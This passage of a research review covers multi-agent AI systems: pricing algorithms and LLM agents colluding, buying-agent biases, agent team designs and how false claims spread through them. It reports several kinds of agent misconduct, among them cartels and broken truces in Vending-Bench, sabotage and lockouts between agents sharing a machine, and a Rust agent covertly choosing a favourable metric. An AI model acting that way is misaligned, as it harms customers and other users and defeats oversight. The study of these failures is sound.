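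Comparing different kinds of local market suggests that competition had weakened. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations with no competitor nearby should have gained too, but their margins did not rise. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them used the software, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station gains few customers by cutting its price if its rival does the same within minutes, so instant matching can discourage price cuts even though it looks competitive.

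These figures differ from those in the first version of the study, which Assad and her co-authors circulated in 2020. That version put the average increase at 9%, and the increase in two-station markets where both stations adopted at 28%. The pattern was the same in both versions, so the finding that the effect requires every competitor to adopt is more reliable than the exact percentages.

The study also cannot show how the programs kept margins up. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any fuel brand or software firm behaved anti-competitively. Competing stations may also have used the same program. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. Two copies of a program may coordinate more easily than programs built separately, and a supplier that holds data from competing clients could coordinate their prices itself.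 In either case, the stations' decisions would share a cause, so their prices would not be fully independent even though the stations have different owners.

### Language-model sellers

Language models can collude much sooner than Q-learning sellers, which begin with an arbitrary table, because they were trained on text about price wars and cartels. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10 and resold it, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

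When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence than an explicit agreement. Full competition would also lead sellers with identical goods and costs to the same price, just above 10. Anthropic did not report the matched price or how often each result occurred.

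Other experimenters have seen the same behaviour. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post, reports that every language model tested in an eight-round auction used a chat channel to negotiate price floors, though nothing in its instructions suggested doing so.

The longest-running evidence comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs. Several language-model agents each run a simulated vending machine at the same location for a year. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, and the test scores each agent by its final bank balance. In February 2026 Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, by Andon Labs, describes a later contest in which Claude Fable 5, also from Anthropic, was the only one of three models to start price collusion. In Andon Labs' other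 business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

The agents do not always keep their agreements. In the July 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 joined or proposed similar schemes and broke 11 truces. Opus 5 had noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $7,000 for Opus 5. These cartels seem less stable than those of Calvano's programs, which punished cheating so reliably that it was rarely profitable. Customers benefit when an agent breaks a truce, so counting agreements overstates the harm to them.

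In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, writes that Anthropic traced the behaviour to two kinds of training, one on business tasks and one on resisting hostile agents. He adds that the cartels, lies and threats disappeared once Anthropic left both out of the training of Claude Opus 4.8. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this model still fixed prices, though less than its predecessors, and that it earned less money. Successive models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

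Even so, the explanation is plausible, and it would make the cartels a clear case of independent optimisation. A business wants an agent that other agents cannot cheat, and training can make it tougher. The same toughness may hurt customers, whose interests were not part of the training goal.

### Buying agents and the first offer

Customers can use agents too. A careful buying agent could compare far more offers than a person has time for, which should make collusion harder and reward good sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tests how well current models do this in an open-source simulated market, built at Microsoft, where some language-model agents act for customers and others for businesses. A customer's agent searches for suitable businesses, asks them questions, may negotiate, and then buys. The researchers generate the customers' wishes and the businesses' goods and prices, so they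 can calculate the best possible match and measure how far the agents fall short of it.

The strongest models came close to the best outcome only when the search step worked ideally, and results worsened sharply as the market grew. Every model also strongly tended to accept the first proposal it received, so a fast reply gave 10 to 30 times as much advantage as better quality.

If ten restaurants answer a customer's request, an agent that compares all ten will find the one that suits the customer best. An agent that takes the first reply will find it only one time in ten, if reply speed is unrelated to quality. The result could get worse over time, because a restaurant would gain more customers by answering a second sooner than by cooking better food. Businesses that each respond sensibly to this incentive will spend money on speed that customers do not value.

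These results come from models available in 2025, and the bias may have changed since. In one of Anthropic's 2026 experiments, newer models were better at detecting a source that lied to them. That skill is relevant to buying, but the experiment did not test whether the models compare offers before choosing.

### What a market designer can change

The company or authority that runs a market can change its rules and still let sellers set every price. The simplest rule would hold back any new price that is, say, ten times the cheapest comparable offer until a person confirms it. This would have stopped the Amazon spiral. Like the price bands on US shares, it would prevent extreme errors but not a margin that is 15% too high.

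For buying agents, the marketplace could collect offers for a fixed time and present them all at once, much as the CME reopened E-mini trading with an auction. Sellers would gain no advantage by responding faster within that window. If buyers still favoured the first offer listed, listing offers in random order would match them with sellers at random. Ranking offers by quality would help buyers more, but the marketplace would have to measure quality reliably, and sellers would try to influence the measure.

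A marketplace can also make price cuts more rewarding. In 2023 the economists Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied rules that give sellers more exposure to customers when they lower their prices. Their simulations with Q-learning sellers suggested that such rules can benefit customers, although the rules may need to take sellers' past prices into account. Calvano's results also support making it easy for new sellers to enter, since the profit gain was lower when there were more sellers and when one seller entered and left the market.

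Another option is to limit what sellers can see. Retaliation depends on noticing a price cut quickly, and both Amazon's data feeds and Germany's petrol database make that easy. But customers use the same information to find cheaper sellers, and restricting only some sellers' access can weaken competition. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied petrol retailers after a competition case was settled and one firm lost its detailed, up-to-date data on rivals' prices. The firm could no longer react quickly to its rivals, which in effect committed it to its own prices, and margins rose. The study does not show what would happen if every firm lost the data.

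Closing private channels between selling agents would remove the easiest way to form a cartel, though Anthropic's agents still matched prices without such a channel. It would also remove useful evidence, because competition law mainly targets explicit agreements, and messages like those in Vending-Bench Arena could help prove such an agreement between real firms. Tacit collusion by programs leaves no such record and, as Clark and Ershov point out, is legal in most countries.

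Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that respond to price cuts in ways that keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues propose similar tests during investigations, which authorities could never run on a human manager. But profits fell when trained programs were paired with new partners, which suggests that a program may look competitive against a test opponent and still learn to collude with its regular rivals. The test would therefore have to include those rivals' programs and run long enough for them to adapt to one another. Clark and Ershov also want authorities to survey which stations use which software, to find competitors that rely on the same program.

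## Teams of language-model agents with and without a coordinator

Pricing programs and buying agents work for owners with different interests. A company can also assign several language-model agents to one of its own tasks. It then decides which agent does what, which agents check the results and which agents may communicate with each other. These agents share a goal, but they may still do worse together than one agent would alone.

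A single agent keeps everything it has read and done in one record. A team can investigate several possibilities at once, and one member may catch another's mistake, but each member knows about the others' work only through their messages.

### Five arrangements on an equal budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares five agent arrangements on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The 2026 revision covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one arrangement and one benchmark. Every arrangement had the same tools, task prompts and reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt.

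- Single agent: one agent does the whole task.
- Independent: three agents attempt the task without any contact, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
- Centralised: a coordinator divides the task among three agents and checks what they return, for up to five rounds.
- Decentralised: three agents read one another's work and debate it over three rounds until they settle on an answer.
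- Hybrid: a coordinator directs the agents, who can also exchange some messages directly.

"Independent" here means that the three agents are isolated from one another. They run on the same model, have the same task and serve the same owner, so the experiment does not cover agents that different developers optimised separately, or agents with conflicting goals. The arrangement is also deliberately weak, because it lacks even a majority vote, which would be easy to add in practice.

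The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over the models. Three figures for isolated agents are approximate because they come from percentage changes.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Isolated agents | With a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft (sequential planning) | 0.568 | 0.170 | 0.282 |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 0.349 | about 0.55 | 0.631 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 0.629 | about 0.56 | 0.621 |
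| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 0.318 | about 0.21 | 0.319 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 0.522 | 0.444 | 0.506 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.278 |

A coordinator raised success by 81% on financial analysis but halved it on PlanCraft, a planning test in which agents make objects in the game Minecraft and each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks on the crafting grid and finished in three turns. A coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Dividing the work saved nothing, since a lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory.

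The extra messages also used up the token budget. Across the benchmarks, coordinated teams took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. A team and a single agent each had 4,800 tokens in total, so a team had about 170 tokens per turn, compared with about 670 for a single agent.

Financial analysis is easier to divide among agents. One agent can read the news and regulatory announcements while another reads company filings and a third estimates the effect on operations. The coordinator then combines their findings. But isolated agents, which exchanged no messages, achieved about 70% of the coordinator's gain, so most of the benefit apparently came from searching in parallel.

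On Terminal-Bench, the team with a coordinator did worse than both the single agent and the isolated agents. Kim and colleagues suggest that there was little to coordinate, since the agents had only two tools. This result is less certain than the one for planning, because the researchers ran only 20 tasks, and the margin of error for each combination of model and arrangement was about 20 percentage points either way.

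### Failed tasks and the figure of 17.2

To compare reliability, one can divide the team's failure rate by the single agent's:

error ratio = (1 − team success) / (1 − single-agent success)

On planning tasks, a team of isolated agents fails 83.0% of the time, 1.92 times the single agent's rate of 43.2%. Adding a coordinator prevents some of the additional failures, but the team still fails 71.8% of the time, or 1.66 times as often as a single agent. On financial analysis, the coordinated team fails 36.9% of the time compared with 65.1% for a single agent, a ratio of 0.57.

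Articles about this research more often quote two much larger numbers, 17.2 for isolated agents and 4.4 for coordinated teams. These are not ratios of failed tasks. A single agent fails 43.2% of the planning tasks, so even a team that failed every one would fail only 2.3 times as often. A ratio of 17.2 would require the single agent to succeed more than 94% of the time.

The larger numbers are "trace-level" estimates, which Kim and colleagues derived from the tokens in the agents' logs to measure how much extra work errors cause as they pass through a team. They calculated one value per arrangement and applied it to all six benchmarks. The value for isolated agents is hard to interpret, because the definition refers to coordination failures between agents and isolated agents never interact. The measure also had no statistically significant effect of its own on success once the researchers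 accounted for other properties of the teams (p = 0.66).

In their classification of errors, isolated agents left out facts they had already established at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 8.3% for coordinated teams. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or two agents taking the same job, occurred at a rate of 1.8% with a coordinator alone. The rate rose to 12.4% in the hybrid arrangement, where agents also had direct contact with one another, which created more opportunities for confusion.

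### How far the comparison can predict

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's score from properties such as the model's general ability, the number of tools and the single agent's score. On configurations left out of the fitting, the equation accounted for only 37% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.373), but it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of them.

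That success did not carry over to newer models. In web research tests with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, the equation ranked the hybrid arrangement first for all three models, but the hybrid arrangement was not the best for any of them. A coordinated team beat a single agent with each model. Isolated agents did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 but slightly better with both Gemini models. The main experiment used models available in 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to what current teams can do.

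The paper's best-known rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and terminal work. But the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and when the researchers allowed for this, the term in the equation that expresses the rule was no longer statistically significant (p rose from 0.004 to 0.105). The effect that remained significant mainly shows that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

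The token budgets may not have been equal either. Single agents and coordinated teams had almost the same average success rate, 0.466 and 0.463, but the paper reports three times as many successes per thousand tokens for single agents, which would be impossible if both had used the same number of tokens. Perhaps the messages between agents were not counted in the reasoning budget, in which case the comparison favours the teams.

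One smaller experiment mixed strong and weak models from the same company. On web research, a weak coordinator with strong workers did slightly better than a strong coordinator with weak workers for all three companies tested (0.21 versus 0.19 with OpenAI's models, for example). The differences are small, but an owner with a limited budget should probably not spend most of it on the coordinator.

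### How a false claim becomes a consensus

A coordinator can stop an error by checking the agents' work, but if it only forwards that work, it will spread the error to the whole team. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual false claims through teams of agents. Suppose one agent writes that a program needs version 2 of a software library. A second agent writes code for version 2, and a third tests the code with version 2 installed. The whole team then appears to agree that the program needs version 2, although no agent has checked the claim.

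Xie and colleagues model this much as epidemiologists model an infection. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i currently relies on the false claim. After one more round it becomes

new sᵢ = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ)]

Here δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim, and β is the probability that an agent relying on the claim convinces another agent that reads its message. The product runs over every agent j whose messages reach agent i, and gives the probability that none of them convinces agent i.

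A claim that few agents hold at first will spread if βρ > δ. The spectral radius, ρ, depends on who reads whom. If every agent in a team of n reads all the others, ρ is n − 1.

The best-fitting values for decentralised teams were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. In a team of three agents that all read one another, βρ is then 0.74, about thirty times δ. If one of the three starts with the false claim, the model predicts that the average share of agents relying on it will rise from 33% to 57% after one round and 75% after two.

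In teams organised around a central hub, β was higher, at 0.67, and the claim eventually reached every agent. In layered teams, which pass work from stage to stage, it reached 92% of agents. The fitted δ was at most 0.025 in every arrangement, so agents rarely gave up a false claim once they had accepted it.

These results are compatible with the coordinator's success in financial analysis, because that coordinator cross-checked the agents' findings before combining them. The researchers planted the false claims, so the experiment does not show how often such claims arise in ordinary work. The model also assumes that each attempt to convince an agent is independent of the others, which is doubtful when all the agents run on the same language model.

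### Kinds of breakdown

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied 150 logs of agent teams at work and identified 14 kinds of failure. They then labelled more than 1,600 logs from seven software frameworks. The failures fall into three categories:

- System design, including ambiguous instructions and badly defined roles.
- Misalignment between agents, including agents that work from different understandings of the same task.
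- Task verification, where the team does not check its result properly.

According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an earlier version of the study, based on about 200 logs, attributed 42% of failures to the first category, 37% to the second and 21% to the third. The person who sets up the team could prevent many of these failures by writing clearer roles and messages. But the percentages are probably out of date, because they come from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and newer models may handle the same poor instructions better.

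The same kinds of failure still occur. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team in which one agent held the correct view, but the group dropped it after the other agents criticised it. In another team, whose agents worked in sequence, the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

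Logs of failed runs are not enough to judge how likely each kind of error is to make a team fail, because successful teams may also misread messages and recover. A more recent classification, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), has this limitation because it examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer.

### Adding agents to check the work

If teams fail because nobody checks the result properly, adding checkers might help. Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tried this on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench. Their three-agent team had one agent to solve the task, one to test the solution and one to summarise the work. The five-agent team added an agent that explored the computer first and another that gave final approval. The seven-agent team divided the work further. Larger teams were allowed to use more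 tokens, unlike in Kim and colleagues' study.

With GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, they obtained these results:

| Agents | Share of attempts that succeeded | Tokens written, compared with one agent | Tasks solved in every run, as a share of those solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.296 | 1 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.341 | 2 times | 46% |
| 5 | 0.348 | 2.4 times | 36% |
| 7 | 0.315 | 4.2 times | 46% |

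Average success peaked at five agents. The seven-agent team ran out of time on an average of 50 tasks per run, compared with about three for a single agent. With the even smaller GPT-5-nano, success stayed near 10% at every team size.

The last column matters most for reliability, because a user who gives a team one task needs it to succeed that time. Of the tasks a team solved at least once, it solved fewer than half on every run, and adding agents did not improve this. The figure for five agents is low partly because that team had five runs and the single agent had only three. A team that solves a task 80% of the time has a 51% chance of solving it three times in a row but only a 33% chance of solving it five times in a row.

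Sander and colleagues think that later agents tend to accept earlier agents' framing of the problem. If the solver misunderstands the task and the tester shares the misunderstanding, the approver sees that the two agree and has little reason to object. The checkers' failures would then be correlated, like those of two pumps that share contaminated oil. The researchers recommend instructing checkers to challenge the work and look for faults, but they did not test whether this helps.

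### Groups without a coordinator

Agents can also organise themselves through a shared forum. In one August 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings on a forum, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Anthropic compared this group with agents that searched assigned parts of the code without communicating. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model.

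The communicating group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. But the group used 27 million tokens and the separate agents 6.5 million, which narrows the gap to about 9.9 flaws per million tokens against 3.2. The group could also search anywhere in the projects, while the separate agents were told to focus on the core directories. About half the flaws the group found were outside those directories. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in flaws found per token in the core code.

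Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the separate agents found nine that the much larger search missed. Agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The experiment does not show how much of their success came from communication, because they also had more freedom to choose where to look. The task also suits a loosely organised group, because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil the other agents' work.

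Anthropic's second experiment required much closer cooperation. Groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. Anthropic told some groups only to form teams and work together. It gave others a list of teams to form, such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing. In a third version, it named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from that agent.

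All three versions produced similarly bad games, with incomprehensible user interfaces and action too fast for a human player. Naming a chief executive nominally centralised control, but Anthropic does not mention any agreed interfaces between the parts of the game or any plan for combining them. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about what a detailed design could have achieved.

The choice of model made more difference. In groups of 80, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but many conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted by working largely in their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents often worked on shared files and still got a high proportion of their changes accepted.

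Agents that run on the same model may also clash because they make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started together each created a separate line of development and named it "mvp-game-loop". A central rule for assigning names would have prevented this, just as the lower address number settles a tie between two TCAS units.

### Better business results, worse conduct

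A team of agents can complete a task in a way that a single agent on the same model would reject. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams, all running on Claude Opus 4.1. In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy advised a client on a business goal. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, based these ten on conduct that US regulators had alleged was unlawful. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that a real lender had allegedly pursued through discriminatory loans.

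The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to recommend news articles that would get many views, from a collection in which false stories tended to get more views. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

A language model scored the consultancy's proposals for business value and ethics. The "ethics score" measures how well the proposals followed the principles that Anthropic, Claude's developer, publishes for the model. For the software, the researchers counted the false stories it recommended and the sepsis cases it missed.

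On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. The ethics gap in the consultancy tasks was 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7. It was still 2.27 points among proposals that engaged with the request, which leaves out refusals. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, also scored the teams lower, at 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

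The transcripts suggest two causes. First, managers divided each task into narrow parts, and agents tended to overlook any concern that was not written into their part. An agent preparing financial projections considered only the projections, whereas a single agent working alone saw the whole proposal. Second, agents that noticed a problem could not make the others act on it. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored emails from these agents and then stopped writing to them. In the software team, one agent proposed a method that would maximise misinformation, and a second approved it despite having written a more balanced one itself.

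Good conduct by every agent therefore did not guarantee good conduct by the team. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents in hierarchies, flat groups and other structures. The gap did not depend strongly on the structure, and simple forms of review did not close it.

Replacing Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5 narrowed the ethics gap between single agents and teams in two tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task, both single agents and teams behaved better with the newer model, but the gap stayed at 0.142.

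The gap was also mostly absent with OpenAI's models, but this was not always a good sign. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores with or without a team. Teams running on GPT-5-mini were much less effective than single agents, partly because they could not send emails in the required format.

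## Agents with separate instructions in a shared workspace

The agents in a company's team share one task. Agents that work for different people, with different instructions, can also use the same server or code repository. Nobody has divided the work between them, and an agent may not detect the others until something it built stops working.

### Three agents and one program

In another of its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic staged an encounter of this kind, prompted by behaviour it had seen in real use. It gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a machine running a Python program, and told each copy to convert the program into a different language, such as Rust or TypeScript. None knew about the others at first. Each conversion would replace the original, so at most one could end up in use. The agents had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

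An agent that finds its version of the program gone cannot tell from that alone whether another agent was following different instructions or someone was attacking its work. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the obstruction was deliberate. They protected their own versions and sabotaged the others', which gave the other agents more reason to suspect the same. The sabotage became more aggressive over time and included shutting other agents out of the machine and planting harmful code that seemed to come from someone else. The Enactors in the AWS outage also undid each other's work, but they did not retaliate, because they had no way to represent another program's motives.

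Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent refused to take part any longer.
- Truce: all three agreed on a settlement, for example to stand down.
- Not settled: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

With Claude Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful episodes, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions. They then removed their harmful code, left written apologies and asked for a human to step in.

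Greater capability did not by itself bring better coordination. The two Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace, and some of these episodes still count as truces because the agents later reversed the lockout. Technical skill helps an agent pursue any goal, including winning a fight over a server. To make peace, an agent must also consider what instructions could explain the others' behaviour, and stop following its own instructions when those no longer make sense. Anthropic attributes the older models' escalation to their failure to consider the other agents' goals. It also sees a tension in autonomy, since users want agents that get past obstacles without help, and such agents can see another agent as an obstacle.

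Mythos 5 still did far better than the 4.6 models, so coordination can improve alongside capability, though capability does not guarantee it. In a related problem, where agents from different developers compete for limited resources such as charging slots or bandwidth, more intelligence can also make the collective result worse (Johnson, 2026, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*).

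A truce is also a poor measure of whether the users got what they wanted. If all three agents stop and wait for a human, nobody has a converted program until the human decides. That is probably the right outcome, since only the users or their employer can decide which instruction should take priority. In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, the agents decided for themselves by testing which version ran fastest. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents then accepted the result and gave up their users' instructions.

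The contest, like the tie-break between two TCAS units, gives all sides a rule for deciding who yields. But aviation authorities approved the TCAS rule in advance. These agents invented theirs during the dispute, and one of them chose the criterion in order to win. Nobody had asked the two users who lost whether speed was what mattered.

Anthropic wrote the contradiction into the agents' instructions, so the percentages apply only once a conflict exists and don't measure how often such conflicts arise at work. Each episode also used three copies of the same model. In a mixed group, one aggressive model might prevent a truce, because all three agents must agree to a truce but any one of them can end the conflict by force.

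### Copies that make the same choice

Those copies clashed because their instructions differed. Copies with the same instructions can clash too. For example, 18 of 30 game-building agents chose the same name for their separate work. If 30 people each picked at random from 100 equally popular names, at least two would almost certainly pick the same one, but we would not expect 18 of them to do so.

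Anthropic saw the same thing in less technical work. Agents in a writing workshop had no guidance on subject matter, yet several of them, in several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, agents had to build something impressive, and more than half chose either a program that renders images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

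Such coincidences matter more when the agents share a limited resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

A simplified example shows why each agent would do this. Suppose ten agents compete and the system gives each free place to a request picked at random. If every agent sends one request a second, each gets a tenth of the places. An agent that switches to 30 a second gets 30/39 of them, or 77%. Once all ten have switched, each gets a tenth again, but the system must handle 300 requests a second instead of 10. An agent that went back to one request a second alone would get only 1 place in 271, so none has a reason to do so.

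In this example, agents built on quite different models would have the same incentive. Using copies of one model probably makes the flood arrive sooner, because they all find the same trick at about the same time. The owner of the queue could remove the incentive by limiting each agent's requests or giving out numbered places. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on such rules, but notes that this depends on how inclined they are to cooperate.

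In the beta-factor model's terms, a large share of such copies' failures have a common cause. Anthropic also links the collusion in its pricing game to this similarity. It expects agents in real-world use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. It still expects many agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. Its tests can't show how much more, because they compared copies of Claude only with one another, not with groups of people.

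### Agreement among 1,000 agents

Agents can also become alike by copying one another. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied this in groups of up to 1,000 agents making a meaningless choice. *Science Advances* published a version in 2026.

At the start, half the agents support the label "k" and half support "z". The experimenters' program repeatedly picks one agent at random, shows it the current choice of every other agent, and asks which label it wants to support. The agents have no memory of earlier turns. Their instructions call the other agents "friends" but do not ask for agreement, and different wordings made little difference to the more advanced models.

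Let m be the share of agents supporting k minus the share supporting z. For nearly all of the ten models tested, the probability that an agent chooses k was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here β is the "majority force" and is unrelated to the β in the pump model. If β is 0, every agent in effect tosses a coin. Suppose 60% of the group supports k, so m is 0.2. With β = 2, the next agent chooses k with probability 0.69, which is more than 60%, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, the probability is only 0.55, so the majority tends to shrink; the dividing line between the two cases is β = 1.

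For a group to reach complete agreement within a reasonable time, β must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models β also falls as the group grows, which limits how large a group can agree. De Marzo and colleagues put the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents. The figures for the largest groups are the least certain, since GPT-4 Turbo completed only one timed run at that size. All these models date from 2023 and 2024.

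It is unclear why β falls. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurement and attributed the limit to perception. Agents recognised a three-to-one majority in a list of any length, but had more trouble with close votes in longer lists. But De Marzo and colleagues found that list length made no major difference when they asked models only to count, and concluded that the social setting mattered. An experiment that gave each agent the totals could help decide between the two explanations.

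The task was deliberately simple. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) points out that it had no right answer, no reward and no unequal information, and that De Marzo himself said the result does not show that agents can work together on complex tasks. Agreement is useful when any common choice will do, as when deciding which side of the road to drive on. *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, AlphaGalileo's press notice about the study, warns that groups of agents can also agree unanimously on a wrong decision.

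A follow-up study gave the agents opinions they cared about, in the limited sense that the models leaned one way before hearing from anyone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They added a term h for the model's own leaning:

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

With β = 2 and h = 0.1, a slight leaning towards opinion A, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A with probability 0.60. If 90% of the group already supports B, the probability falls to 0.06. That is less than A's 10% share, so the group stays with B although every member leans towards A. With a stronger leaning, h = 0.5, the probability would be 0.23 and support for A would recover.

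Groups running on Google's Gemma 3 27B could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with 30% for a ChatGPT model. "Misalignment" here means that a group holds the opposite of its own leaning, regardless of which opinion is better.

Agents added temporarily can also push a group into such a state. The researchers added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after those agents were removed. On another topic, renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues write that small numbers of hostile agents can tip a group, but the 35 agents made up 41% of the combined group.

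### A fact that only one member knows

Conformity does most harm when one member has information that the others lack. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, tasks in which the facts everyone knows point to a wrong answer, and the right one emerges only if members pool what each of them alone knows. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents choose where to evacuate people:

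| | West City | East Town | North Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four know | Reached by a bridge; hotels have supplies | Reached by a tunnel; shelter and volunteers are ready | Reached by a driveway and by trails, but a mudslide blocks the trails; the school lacks privacy |
| What one agent knows | The river is just below the bridge | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel | – |
| What another agent knows | A dam upstream is about to release water | A large fire is blocking the truck | – |

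North Hill is the right choice because the river is about to flood the bridge and the truck is probably stuck on the way to the tunnel. However, it looks like the worst choice based only on the facts that all the agents share. No agent can work out either danger alone, and none knows that the others have different information.

Li and colleagues built 65 such tasks and tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The agents could use a fact once one of them had mentioned it. Their main failure was not asking what the others might know. Larger groups did worse. A short, structured procedure for sharing information improved the results substantially.

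GPT-4.1 generated most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that the model usually solved with all the facts and usually failed, before discussion, without all of them. The 30.1% figure is therefore not an error rate for ordinary teamwork.

People fall into the same trap. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human groups talked much more about facts they all knew, and found the right answer less often than groups whose members had all the information. Li and colleagues compared people with GPT-4.1 on three of their tasks:

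| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for the agents, although the agents were better at the tasks when they had all the facts.

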